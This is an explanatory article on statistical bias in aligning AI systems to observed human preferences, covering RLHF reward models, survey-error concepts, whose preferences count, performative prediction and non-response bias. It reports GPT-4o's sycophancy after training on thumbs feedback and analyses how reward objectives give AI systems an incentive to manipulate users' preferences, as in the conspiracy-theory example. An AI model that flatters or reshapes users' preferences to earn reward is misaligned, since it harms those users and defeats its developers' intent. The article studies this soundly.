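# Statistical biases in aligning AI systems to observed human preferences

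## What does it mean to align an AI system to observed preferences?

Developers train many AI systems, especially chatbots, to behave in ways that people's past actions show they would like. These actions include picking one of two answers, pressing a thumbs-up button and clicking on a link. Records of such actions make up the *preference data*, and a *rater* is anyone whose judgement or behaviour goes into them, whether a hired worker or an ordinary user who didn't intend a click as feedback. The data always come from particular people, answers and occasions. If the people and occasions differ systematically from those the system is meant to serve, the data have a statistical bias, and training carries the bias into the system.

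Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, call this practice *empirical* alignment. Two functions, f and g, map a model's parameters θ and the alignment target ω into a common space, where the distance between them is ‖f(θ) − g(ω)‖. Alignment is then any process that takes this distance into account when changing θ. It is empirical when ω consists of observed human behaviour and prescriptive when ω comes from axioms fixed in advance. Rodemann and colleagues prefer prescriptive alignment. Their definition of alignment covers many training methods, and the best-known empirical one is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

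### From a choice to a score

RLHF starts with a language model that can already answer questions. Pretraining on web text only teaches a model to continue text, so developers first fine-tune it on example answers. Then they collect comparisons by having the model write two responses to a prompt (a question or an instruction) and asking a rater to pick the better one. The data consists of the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. The standard method uses no other information about the comparison, such as who the rater was or how close the choice felt.

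To train InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose recipe others copied, OpenAI used about 10,000 examples for the first fine-tuning, comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and 31,000 prompts for the final stage (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

The comparisons serve to fit a *reward model*, which gives each response a score. Developers usually build it from the fine-tuned language model, with a small added layer that turns the model's last internal state into one number. To get from choices to numbers they need an assumption about how scores and choices hang together, and most of them use the Bradley–Terry model. It makes the chance of preferring response A to response B a logistic function of the difference in their scores r:

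P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Inverting the formula converts a percentage into a score gap. If 63% of raters prefer A to B, then r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.63/0.37), or about 0.53. An even split gives a gap of 0, and a 90% majority gives about 2.2. Only the gaps affect the predicted choices, so adding 100 to every score changes none of them.

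For a single comparison the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

L = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is ln 2, about 0.69, when both responses have the same score. It is lower when the chosen response scores higher and higher when the rejected one does. Suppose many raters compare the same two responses and a share p of them choose A. If Δ is A's score minus the other response's, the average loss is −p ln σ(Δ) − (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(Δ)). Its slope is σ(Δ) − p, so it reaches its minimum where σ(Δ) = p, and the best-fitting gap is the log-odds of the observed share. (If every rater picks A, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows; developers commonly stop after one pass through the data to avoid overfitting.) Fitting the observed share can introduce bias because p covers only the raters who happened to answer, and the loss contains no term for anyone else.

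The last stage trains the language model itself, now under the name *policy*: a probability distribution π over responses to a prompt. The policy produces a response, the reward model scores it, and an optimiser makes high-scoring responses more likely. Pushed too far, this yields text that scores well without being any better, so developers subtract a penalty for straying from the starting model π₀:

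maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here E is the average over prompts x and the policy's responses y. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the starting one, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. A large β keeps the policy close to where it began.

Direct preference optimisation trains the policy directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. Instead of deliberate comparisons, learning from clicks uses records of ordinary use, and learning by copying uses example responses for the model to imitate.

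### Where observed preferences still enter training

RLHF no longer dominates the field as it did when ChatGPT appeared. Lambert divides current practice into imitation of examples, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer to a maths problem or runs the code. DeepSeek-R1's developers, for instance, first trained the reasoning model at large scale on checkable problems, then used preference reward models at the end to polish the result. Lambert sees preference tuning as mostly about style and qualities that are hard to quantify.

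Documents from the laboratories show that preferences still play a part in alignment. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company chooses reward signals by considering whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec (OpenAI's written rules for its models), and whether users like them. An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as a further signal. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company starts from the Model Spec and then uses signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to teach its models how to apply it.

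Developers' 2026 disclosures describe the same mixture. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes post-training that aims at the values in the company's written constitution, and also mentions workers from data platforms who help improve the models through "preference selection". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure about Claude Opus 5 for the European market, includes preference data for reinforcement learning in the training corpus. According to the same summary, chats may also enter training when a user sends feedback with the thumbs buttons. Google (2026) lists human-preference data in its disclosure for Gemini. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is vaguer. It lists interactions with ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, subject to opt-outs, and data that OpenAI created with experienced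 professionals, but it does not separate ratings from the rest.

Outsiders can't easily judge how much observed preferences affect a model's behaviour. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that the relative weights of its reward signals shape how a model behaves after training, but did not publish the weights. Developers also increasingly use another language model to judge responses. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, a paper on what AI developers could learn from survey research, doubt that this avoids human response biases, since models trained on human data can show many of the same ones.

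### The reward model as a statistical estimate

Developers need a reward model to score responses beyond those compared in the data, on behalf of people whose preferences weren't collected. Its scores are therefore estimates, and survey statisticians have terms for the ways estimates can go wrong.

The *target population* is the people whose preferences the system is supposed to follow. The *sampling frame* is the pool from which raters can be drawn, such as everyone registered with a crowdwork platform. The *sample* is the part of that pool that did the rating, and in preference data the prompts and responses are also sampled. *Random error* comes from chance in which sample is drawn, so another sample of the same size, taken in the same way, would have given a somewhat different answer. *Bias* is the error that remains after averaging the answers from all the samples that could have been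 drawn.

An invented case shows how differently random error and bias behave. Suppose the target population splits evenly between A and B, so that the true score gap is 0, while on the platform that supplies the raters 63% prefer A. If the developers draw raters at random from the platform, about 95% of their estimates will fall in these ranges:

| Raters | Estimated share for A | Estimated score gap | True score gap |
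|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53.5% to 72.5% | 0.14 to 0.97 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 62.1% to 63.9% | 0.49 to 0.57 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 62.9% to 63.1% | 0.53 to 0.54 | 0 |

The extra raters buy precision about the platform and nothing else. In symbols, with p for the platform's share and n for the number of raters, the expected squared error of the estimated share is

bias² + p(1 − p)/n

and the bias contributes 0.13², or 0.0169, however large n becomes. Fifteen people drawn at random from the target population would have an expected squared error of 0.25/15, about 0.0167. On this measure the fifteen beat the million.

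In practice, developers seldom collect many judgements of the same pair of responses, so a reward model has to pool evidence across thousands of prompts, and its own limits add further error. More data from the same platform still moves the model toward the preferences expressed on that platform rather than those of the public. Testing on a fresh sample from the same source will not reveal this mismatch either. Before releasing the April 2025 update, OpenAI ran A/B tests with a small number of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The results were favourable, but OpenAI later concluded that the tests had lacked the right signals to show the model's sycophancy in enough detail.

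The analogy with surveys has limits. Eckman and colleagues note that a survey estimates a share, such as the proportion of adults without health insurance, whereas labelling supplies patterns from which a model predicts judgements on new cases. The labels on any single item therefore do not have to mirror public opinion, as long as the population's views are reflected across the items. An unusual group of raters causes harm only when the factors that bring people into the data are correlated with how they judge. In their example, researchers who hand out an insurance survey in doctors' waiting rooms will overstate coverage, because insured people are more likely to be there. If the same patients were asked whether a photograph shows a cat, their insurance would hardly matter. Choosing the better of two chatbot responses is usually a matter of opinion, so Eckman and colleagues think RLHF may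 be more exposed to this bias than the older labelling tasks.

### What can go wrong between a population and a dataset

Survey researchers classify these errors using a scheme called *total survey error*. Rodemann and colleagues apply it to alignment, drawing on Groves and Lyberg's 2010 account. The scheme has two branches, one for errors in whom the data represent and one for errors in what the data measure. The right-hand column below gives the equivalent of each error in preference data.

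| Error | In a survey | In preference data |
|---|---|---|
| *Whom the data represent* | | |
| Frame error | The pool leaves out part of the population or includes outsiders | Most future users have no account on the crowdwork platform, and some raters will never use the product |
| Sampling error | Chance decides who in the pool takes part | Chance decides which raters, prompts and pairs of responses come up |
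| Unit nonresponse | Some people refuse or are unable to take part | Some users never press a feedback button; some workers decline the task |
| *What the data measure* | | |
| Operationalisation error | The question captures the concept imperfectly | A click, or a reply to "which is better?", stands in for what would help the person |
| Item nonresponse | Participants leave sensitive questions blank | Raters skip certain prompts; users rate some chats and ignore others |
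| Response bias | The answer departs from the participant's real judgement | A tired rater picks whichever response comes first |
| Omitted variables | The researcher has no access to something that influences the answers | The reward model has no input for the rater's expertise or purpose |

Rodemann and colleagues added omitted variables to the list of errors because the survey scheme does not name them explicitly. They worry that an unrecorded influence can inflate the apparent effect of recorded variables, such as age or sex. They note that sampling error is the only error on the list that shrinks as the dataset grows.

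Survey terms do not map perfectly onto preference data. If a user rates one chat in a hundred, the other ninety-nine are item nonresponse, while a user who never rates anything is unit nonresponse, yet the reward model lacks the same kind of information in both cases. Operationalisation is even harder to assess, because we can measure the gap between a question and a concept only if we have some other access to the concept.

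Of the biases listed, response bias has the longest record of experiments. Survey researchers describe answering a question as a sequence of steps in which a person understands the question, searches memory, forms a judgement and fits it to the options on offer. People often cut this short and settle for the first acceptable answer, which is called *satisficing*. Eckman and colleagues report an experiment by Kern and others in which people labelled tweets for hate speech and offensive language, using randomly assigned screen layouts. People marked more tweets as hateful or offensive when the two questions were on separate screens instead of one, and models trained on those labels performed better on several measures. This shows that screen layout can change what a model learns even when the material being judged is the same. In another study of tweets, by Beck and others, labellers flagged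 fewer of the tweets that came later in the sequence, though the design did not show whether fatigue or something else was the cause. Both studies collected labels on single tweets rather than choices between chatbot responses, so the size of the effects may not carry over to RLHF.

The individual errors stem from general assumptions that, according to Rodemann and colleagues, empirical alignment relies on but often ignores. One is that the sample is representative, which means that whether a judgement enters the data must not depend on what the judgement was, unless the developers know enough about the dependence to correct for it. Another is that there is no confounding, meaning that no hidden cause affects both what a rater sees and what the rater prefers. For example, if experts receive more technical responses and also like them better, the data will make technical language look popular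 with everybody. The third is a defined population, which the other two depend on because a sample can't be called representative until someone has decided whose preferences count. Eckman and colleagues ask whether that should be the people who regularly use a model or the people it affects, and leave the answer to later work.

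## Whose preferences is the system meant to learn?

Developers can't measure "human preferences" without deciding whose preferences to include, how to weight them, and when to record them. They could include hired raters, users, citizens, people who never use the system but live with its effects, or people not yet born. They could give equal weight to each person, each message or each payment. They could record preferences before or after people reflect, and before or after they use the system. Developers who rely on a log of thumbs-up clicks make all these choices by default, because they include only users, give each click equal weight, and record preferences in the moment, during use.

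Suppose a service has 1,000 users. Of these, 300 use it frequently, and 70% of them prefer answer A to answer B. The other 700 use it occasionally, and 35% of them prefer A. In a month, a frequent user sends 28 messages and pays $7, while an occasional user sends 3 messages and pays $3.

| Unit of counting | Frequent users' part of the total | Share for A | Score gap, A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
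| Message | 8,400 of 10,500 (80%) | 63% | 0.53 |
| Dollar | $2,100 of $4,200 (50%) | 52.5% | 0.10 |
| Person | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 45.5% | −0.18 |

If frequent users account for a fraction f of the total, the share for A is 0.70f + 0.35(1 − f), and A wins whenever f exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. The winner changes between rows even though the data and each person's preferences stay the same.

Every row is correct. A random sample of messages gives an unbiased estimate of the 63%, but as an estimate of what the average user prefers, it is off by 17.5 percentage points. Weighting can correct this, but the developer must first choose which average to estimate. Each way of counting can be defended. Counting messages favours the answer that pleases on the most occasions, though it also gives compulsive users the most influence. Counting people gives each user equal weight, as in a vote. Counting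 dollars gives more weight to the customers whose spending keeps the company in business.

Counting people who don't use the service can change the winner again. Suppose 1,000 people receive letters that users draft with the system, and 60% of them prefer A. If they count equally with the users, A's share rises from 45.5% to 52.75%. The recipients' preferences don't appear in the service's logs, so the developer would have to ask them. Nobody can ask future people, so any figure for them rests on an assumption about what they will want.

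One person's observed preferences can conflict over time. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and order fast food.

In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) think that people's considered preferences differ systematically from their momentary ones. People say they want accurate answers, but in the moment they reward answers that feel right given what they already believe. One remedy is to ask people what they would prefer if one of their beliefs turned out to be false. Kazeev and Phan consider this only a partial fix, since people's existing beliefs can also distort their replies. They conclude that aggregated preferences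 are the wrong target. A developer could accept their evidence but conclude only that preferences should come from people who have had time to think.

### What developers have said about their target

OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), lists the people who shaped the model under the heading "Who are we aligning to?" About 40 contractors supplied example answers and comparisons. The researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and answered their questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's customers supplied the prompts, and for most of the project these customers came from a waiting list whose first members were OpenAI employees. The researchers noted that a customer may want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, which those people may not want.

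They claimed that the technique could align a model to a specific group of people for a specific application, not that any of these groups was "the right source of preferences". They thought it impossible to train one system that matches everyone's preferences at once.

More recent documents focus mainly on whom a model should serve rather than who supplied its training data. In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI wrote that its systems need to reflect the values of "all the people we serve". It compared its Model Spec with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom had to be able to read English. OpenAI listed selection bias and the lack of time for deliberation among the exercise's limitations.

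OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) is more specific about who has authority. It says models should follow a chain of command that ranks instructions from OpenAI, from developers who build on its models, and from users. OpenAI's goal is to benefit humanity, but it does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. The company also says it intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. That intention would be hard to reconcile with giving more weight to the preferences of people who spend more.

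In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. This means the intent of users, developers and OpenAI, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news story based on a Reuters report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

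Anthropic names a similar set of parties: the company itself, the operators who build products on its models, and the users. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith add that helpfulness should reflect care for people's "deep interests and intentions" and is not the same as pleasing the user. This gives people's considered interests priority over what they would click on now.

These statements are about whose wishes matter within a conversation. None of them defines a target population in the statistical sense, with a rule for counting its members. The user in the conversation is usually not the person whose comparisons trained the reward model. If a user asks for a 200-word summary in French, the request settles most of what the model should do, but not how blunt the summary should be or whether to mention a doubtful claim in the original. For those choices the model relies on defaults,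 which may come from other people's preferences.

If personalisation gave every user in the invented service the answer they preferred, nobody would need to know whether A had a majority. This works for matters that concern only the user, provided the system knows the user well enough. New users still start from a default, and OpenAI itself calls defaults powerful. The InstructGPT paper also considers giving different groups their own models, but points out that these might still affect the rest of society. The recipients of the letters, for example, would have no say in how the sender's assistant was personalised. Personalisation also doesn't settle which of Alice's conflicting preferences her assistant should follow.

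### The argument from self-sampling

Rodemann and colleagues ask, more radically, whether the population whose preferences count should contain only humans. They borrow from the study of *observation selection effects*, biases that arise because every observation needs an observer. For example, constants of nature such as the charge of the electron look finely tuned for life. If they had been very different, nobody would have been around to measure them, so we could only have observed values that permit life.

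Under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *self-sampling assumption*, an observer in such cases should reason as if drawn at random from all the observers in a *reference class*. Suppose 90 of 100 people wake up in blue rooms and 10 in red ones, and it is too dark to see the walls. Each should be 90% confident of being in a blue room. The choice of reference class matters, because if it leaves out half the people in blue rooms, the figure for those who remain drops to 45/55, about 82%.

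Rodemann and colleagues argue that empirical alignment faces a dilemma. If the reference class is broad enough to capture every environment in which people will deploy AI, a sample of human behaviour violates the self-sampling assumption because it is biased toward humans. If the class covers only human concerns, the model can hardly generalise beyond them. They add that developers can't avoid the dilemma by leaving the population unspecified, because that amounts to assuming that the sample is all the alignment goal requires.

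Read literally, the argument misapplies the self-sampling assumption, which is about how confident observers should be about their own position. Raters who compare two chatbot answers aren't trying to work out which observer they are. A lopsided pool of raters instead violates the more ordinary assumption that a sample is representative.

As a point about sampling, the charge of bias toward humans works only against a developer who meant to represent more than humans. A survey of French adults isn't biased because it leaves out Germans, and a developer who wants to learn only human preferences makes no sampling error by leaving out other observers. The claim that animals also have preferences that ought to count is a serious moral claim about the target population, but the make-up of the sample can't establish it. And much of what Rodemann and colleagues fear AI will miss, such as structures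 in nature that humans don't perceive or find useful, has no preferences to sample.

The worry about generalisation applies even to a developer who cares only about humans, because people will want help in situations that no rater has seen. But the system would then lack data about those situations or knowledge about the world, and adding non-human observers would not obviously provide either. People who want a bridge to stay up don't need preferences about metal fatigue, as long as the system can apply knowledge of metal fatigue to their purpose.

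Rodemann and colleagues' best evidence comes from board games. AlphaGo, a Go program that learned from records of human play, was weaker than AlphaGo Zero, which learned without them. Other researchers studied a chess program trained without human oversight and extracted sequences of moves that go beyond human skill. In each case, people still chose the goal of winning. The comparison counts against copying human behaviour as a means, but it leaves open whether human preferences should determine the ends. It also counts against RLHF where raters judge means as well as ends, for example if they mark down an excellent move because it looks strange.

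Rodemann and colleagues concede that their alternatives don't resolve the dilemma, because any alignment to humans biases a system away from other entities in nature. They think giving up alignment altogether might be justified for a system built for scientific inference. The part of their argument that still applies to a chatbot meant to serve people is the good advice to state the population before drawing conclusions from the sample.

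### Predictions that change the population

So far, the two groups in the invented service have had fixed preferences. But frequent users may like A more often than occasional users do (70% against 35%) either because people who already liked such answers came back often, or because using the service led people to like A. A single snapshot of the data is compatible with both explanations. If the second is right, the 35% describes people on whom the system has had little effect, the 70% describes similar people later on, and the developer has to choose which of the two sets of preferences the system should learn.

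Rodemann and colleagues call the underlying problem *reflexivity*. People may react to an AI system that developers built by observing them, whereas atoms don't react to what physicists conclude about them.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this a mathematical form. A prediction is *performative* if acting on it changes the outcome that it was meant to predict. For instance, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Machine learning usually assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues instead let each model, with parameters θ, bring about its own distribution D(θ), and they evaluate the model on that distribution. The result is the *performative risk*:

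PR(θ) = the average of the loss ℓ(z; θ) over examples z drawn from D(θ)

Changing θ therefore changes the predictions and also the data that test them. This gives two different senses in which a model can be the best one:

- A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk, when each model faces the data that it would itself bring about.
- A model is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower loss on the data that this model brings about. Retraining on those data returns the same model.

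*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) notes that the data a stable model induces can't show that the model is suboptimal. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) contrasts finding a stable model with finding an optimal one, which also requires a counterfactual comparison with the data that other models would have produced.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, which can stand in for a choice between A and B. Imagine a group of users of whom 60% choose A when there is no system, and a mirror-image group of whom 40% do. For the A-leaning group, the model predicts a share of 0.5 + θ. Once the model is in use, the actual share becomes

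0.5 + μ + εθ

where μ is the lean that people bring with them and ε is the strength of the feedback from the prediction. Take μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3. The first model, fitted to people who have never met the system, predicts 60%. After release, 63% choose A. A model retrained on the new data predicts 63%, after which 63.9% choose A, and then about 64.2%. The process settles at θ = μ/(1 − ε), which is a share of 64.3%. This is the stable model, and its predictions are exactly right.

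The optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), so it predicts that 75% will choose A, but 67.5% do. Its expected squared error on individual choices is still 0.225, lower than the stable model's 0.230, because the exaggerated prediction makes the group more uniform and therefore easier to predict.

Neither solution recovers the 60% that people started with. If a developer at the stable point draws a fresh sample of users, the model will fit it perfectly, and the developer won't be able to tell from the sample that the model helped produce those preferences. The optimal model is no safer, because performative risk measures only how well the model predicts, not whether people wanted to change.

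Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl with a definite curve everywhere) and if small changes in the model cause sufficiently small changes in the data. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. With strong convexity, the stable and optimal models also lie close together. Large neural networks don't generally have bowl-shaped losses, so developers of language models can't rely on either guarantee. In an example from *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), methods that look for stable points end up at the model with the highest performative risk when feedback is of intermediate strength.

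### Preferences that the system changes

Perdomo and colleagues assume that releasing the same model at two different times produces the same data. This is doubtful for preferences because people have memories. Someone who has used a persuasive chatbot for a year may react to it differently from someone using it for the first time.

Carroll and colleagues model how a person's preferences can change over time. They start from a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step and receives a reward at each step. They add the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates events. The AI's actions can change the cognitive state, and each cognitive state has its own reward function. They call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to all the reward functions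 the person could come to have.

In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or leave him alone. Bob as he is now never wants to see such material. Bob the conspiracy theorist would always want to see it. He gives the first exposure a reward of −100, but by the next step he has changed, and from then on he gives each exposure +100. The total after three steps is already +100. What the AI should do depends on which Bob does the evaluating:

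- *Real-time reward* adds up Bob's evaluations as he makes them, which is roughly what a recommender system does when it maximises clicks over time. For any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy is to convert him.
- *Final reward* uses only Bob's evaluation at the end. Converting him pays even if the horizon is a single step, because the Bob who objected no longer has a say.
- *Initial reward* uses only Bob's evaluation at the start, and so leaves him alone. But if he was a conspiracy theorist when the developers learned his preferences, the best policy keeps him one, and pulls him back if he happens to drift away.

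Optimizing initial reward can even drive people away from the preferences it is supposed to respect. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though he later evaluates that life at a reward of −10 per step.

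The incentive to influence people doesn't depend on Bob's particular numbers. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about cases with two reward functions, where an action irreversibly moves the person from one to the other. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, a system that maximises real-time reward over a long enough horizon will cause the change. Shortening the horizon removes some of these incentives but creates others. For example, clickbait earns reward immediately and reduces the user's trust only later, so a system that optimises only one step ahead will choose it.

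They also examine five other definitions of what the AI should optimise:

| What the AI optimises | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The evaluations the person would have come to have without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and can still reward unwanted influence |
| Real-time reward, using only policies that leave the person's preferences to develop as they would have without the AI | May permit little beyond doing nothing |
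| Reward at the current step only | Allows clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| One set of preferences that the designers declare correct | Somebody has to choose the set |
| An efficient policy that every reachable version of the person finds at least as good as inaction | If the versions disagree enough, only inaction qualifies |

Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF for language models to final reward, because raters judge a response after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them. They also liken it to optimising only the current step, and acknowledge that both comparisons rest on simplifications. The examples show that certain objectives reward influence, but whether a given system learns to exert it depends on what the system can do and how its developers train it.

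Some evidence suggests that the assumption of fixed preferences fails in practice. Rodemann and colleagues cite a study by Kirk and others, which found that the preferences people showed in conversations with language models differed from those they had stated in a survey beforehand. This doesn't prove that the models changed anyone's mind, since a survey and a conversation may elicit different responses.

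Influence is not always bad, and people may use a tutor or a therapy chatbot because they want to change. Carroll and colleagues point out that Bob's story can be retold so that the influence looks desirable. For instance, the system might nudge a reluctant child into piano lessons that the child comes to love. The rewards can be identical to Bob's, so a developer can't tell from the rewards alone whether the earlier or the later preferences should take priority. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of which of a person's selves to serve, and AI assistants might learn to make similar trade-offs.

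### Defaults that change what people produce

A system can also distort the record of people's preferences while leaving the preferences alone. Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, model people who use AI to produce something they could have made themselves, such as a news article. Each user has a preference x about one feature of the result, say its political slant. The AI has a default a, the average preference according to what it learned in training. Users can tell the AI more about what they want, but being precise takes effort. The AI then combines the message with its default:

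average output = w·x + (1 − w)·a, with w = s²/(s² + n²)

Here s is the spread of preferences that the AI expects, and n is the amount of noise in the user's message. Suppose x = 0, a = 1 and s = 1. A careful user whose message has noise of 0.5 gets an average output of 0.2. A user whose message has noise of 1 gets an average of 0.5, and a user who explains nothing gets the default, 1.

Users choose how much to explain by weighing the effort against the mismatch, and they can also do the work alone for a fixed amount of effort. When the default matches the population's average, people near the average accept it, people further away explain themselves, and those with the most unusual preferences work without the AI. The people who get outputs furthest from what they wanted are those in between, who are just close enough to the default to put up with it.

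Castro and colleagues prove that if the AI's default differs from the population's average, the average output shifts by no more than the AI's bias. The shift approaches zero as either explaining oneself to the AI or working alone becomes effortless, and it approaches the AI's full bias as both come to require great effort. The shift occurs even though users in the model know the default and respond to it rationally.

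Satisfaction ratings would be a poor way to detect such a bias. When the default moves slightly to one side, it moves toward nearly half the users, and their gains almost cancel the others' losses, so average satisfaction hardly changes even though the outputs shift. If a developer then treats the articles people publish as evidence of what they like, the default will look more popular than it is.

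The effect can build up if those outputs train the next version of the AI. Castro and colleagues study this loop, assuming that the default starts out unbiased and that users always work with the AI. If there is a limit to how unusual anyone's preferences can be, all outputs become identical after a finite number of rounds. If there is no limit and the variance of preferences is finite, the outputs never become identical, though their diversity may still shrink toward zero. Letting people work without the AI keeps the variance of outputs above a positive floor.

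The model has a single dimension of preference and holds each person's preference constant. Experiments suggest that real users' preferences are less stable. Castro and colleagues cite Bhat and others, who found that people may adopt an AI's suggestions in their writing even when they disagree with them overall, and Jakesch and others, who found that biased language models could influence the opinions people expressed in writing and shift their views. A developer who sees only the finished text can't tell whether the AI persuaded the writer or the writer just accepted its suggestions to save effort. Comparing the text with the work of people who don't use the AI might help, since in the model their output is exactly what they prefer. But these people aren't a random sample of the population, because their preferences lie furthest from the default.

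## Who gives the feedback, and can weighting make up for who is missing?

Suppose a developer chooses everyone who uses its service as its target population and counts each person equally. Some users will never sign up for rating work, press a feedback button or answer a survey, so the data contain no record of their preferences.

The absence of some people does not bias the feedback if it is unrelated to their opinions, as in Eckman and colleagues' example of insured patients labelling photographs of cats. If the two are related, even weakly, the bias can be large.

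### How a small correlation becomes a large error

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error in a sample average. Let G be a person's opinion: 1 for someone who prefers answer A to answer B, and 0 for anyone else. Let R be 1 for people whose opinion enters the data and 0 for the rest, so that the average of R is f, the fraction of the population in the data. The average opinion in the data is then the average of R·G over the whole population, divided by f. Subtracting the true average gives

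error = mean(R·G)/f − mean(G) = cov(R, G)/f

The covariance is the correlation ρ between R and G, multiplied by their standard deviations, which are √(f(1 − f)) for R and σ for G. Therefore

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

This is only algebra, so it holds however the data came about, as long as people's recorded answers are their real opinions.

Now take a service with a billion users, a million of whom give ratings, so that f is 0.001. Suppose the correlation between responding and preferring A is 0.005, and opinion is evenly split, which makes σ equal to 0.5. The error is

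0.005 × √999 × 0.5 ≈ 0.079

The ratings put A's share at about 58% when the true share is 50%, an error of about 8 percentage points. A random sample of n people has a typical error of 0.5/√n, or about 8 percentage points when n is 40. The million ratings are therefore no more accurate than ratings from 40 people drawn at random. They look much more accurate because the usual 95% margin of error for a million answers is a tenth of a percentage point. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

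In this example, a correlation of 0.005 means that 116 out of every 100,000 people who prefer A give a rating, compared with 84 out of every 100,000 who prefer B. A's supporters are therefore almost 40% more likely to respond. The correlation is tiny mainly because hardly anyone responds, whatever their opinion.

Getting more ratings in the same way won't reduce the error. If the developer collects ten million ratings this way, both groups' response rates will rise tenfold. The middle term of the formula will shrink as f grows, but the correlation will rise to about 0.016, so the error will still be 8 points. If the correlation stayed the same, the error would fall to 2.5 points.

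Large, non-random datasets can still be the better choice if they cover most of the population. Meng compares administrative records covering 80% of a population with a survey of 1% of it that has a 60% response rate. The records give the smaller error unless the correlation between being included and the quantity measured is more than about 26 times as large in the records as in the survey. A feedback button that one user in a thousand presses covers only 0.1% of users, far less than the records cover.

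Meng used a large survey of voters before the 2016 US presidential election to estimate the correlation between responding and saying one would vote for Donald Trump. It was about −0.005, which means that Trump's supporters were slightly underrepresented. At that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, give an estimate about as accurate as answers from 400 randomly chosen voters. Meng could calculate the correlation only because the election result was known. The sample alone isn't enough, because everyone in it responded.

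Pollsters can check their estimates against election results, but AI developers have no equivalent result to check against. To learn how far their raters' average is from the population's, they would need a separate, more careful survey. It would have to cover more than one question, because the correlation between giving feedback and preferring a particular response can differ between comparisons. For example, people who press feedback buttons may differ from the rest of the population in which jokes they prefer, but not in which spreadsheet formulas they prefer.

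### Who the raters are

*HelpSteer3-Preference*, from the chipmaker Nvidia, is one of the better-documented recent datasets. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report that more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions judged about 40,000 comparisons. Scale AI recruited the raters for general, science and coding questions, and the company Translated recruited those for questions in languages other than English.

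| Part of the dataset | Entry requirement | Largest shares of raters |
|---|---|---|
| General | No specialist requirement | US 57.3%, UK 16.9%, Canada 10.8% |
| Science and mathematics | Relevant degree | US 58.9%, UK 17.0%, Canada 10.2% |
| Code | Work experience in software engineering | US 25.3%, India 19.9%, Egypt 15.4% |
| Multilingual | Fluency in the language | China 12.9%, South Korea 7.1%, Taiwan 6.0% |

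The raters are less varied than the figure of 77 countries suggests. Three English-speaking countries supplied 85% of the raters for the general part, which is the largest, with 46% of the comparisons. The entry requirements are sensible for finding out which piece of code works, but they are harder to defend when the question is which explanation of the code most people would like, since software engineers aren't typical readers.

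Wang and colleagues also filtered the ratings after collecting them. Three to five people judged each pair of responses on a scale from "much better" for one to "much better" for the other. The researchers kept the three judgements that agreed most, and dropped the comparison if even those were too far apart. They reasoned that such tasks were too subjective or that raters had missed something. This filtering removes careless answers, but it also removes careful answers from people with unusual preferences, and the two can't be told apart by their scores.

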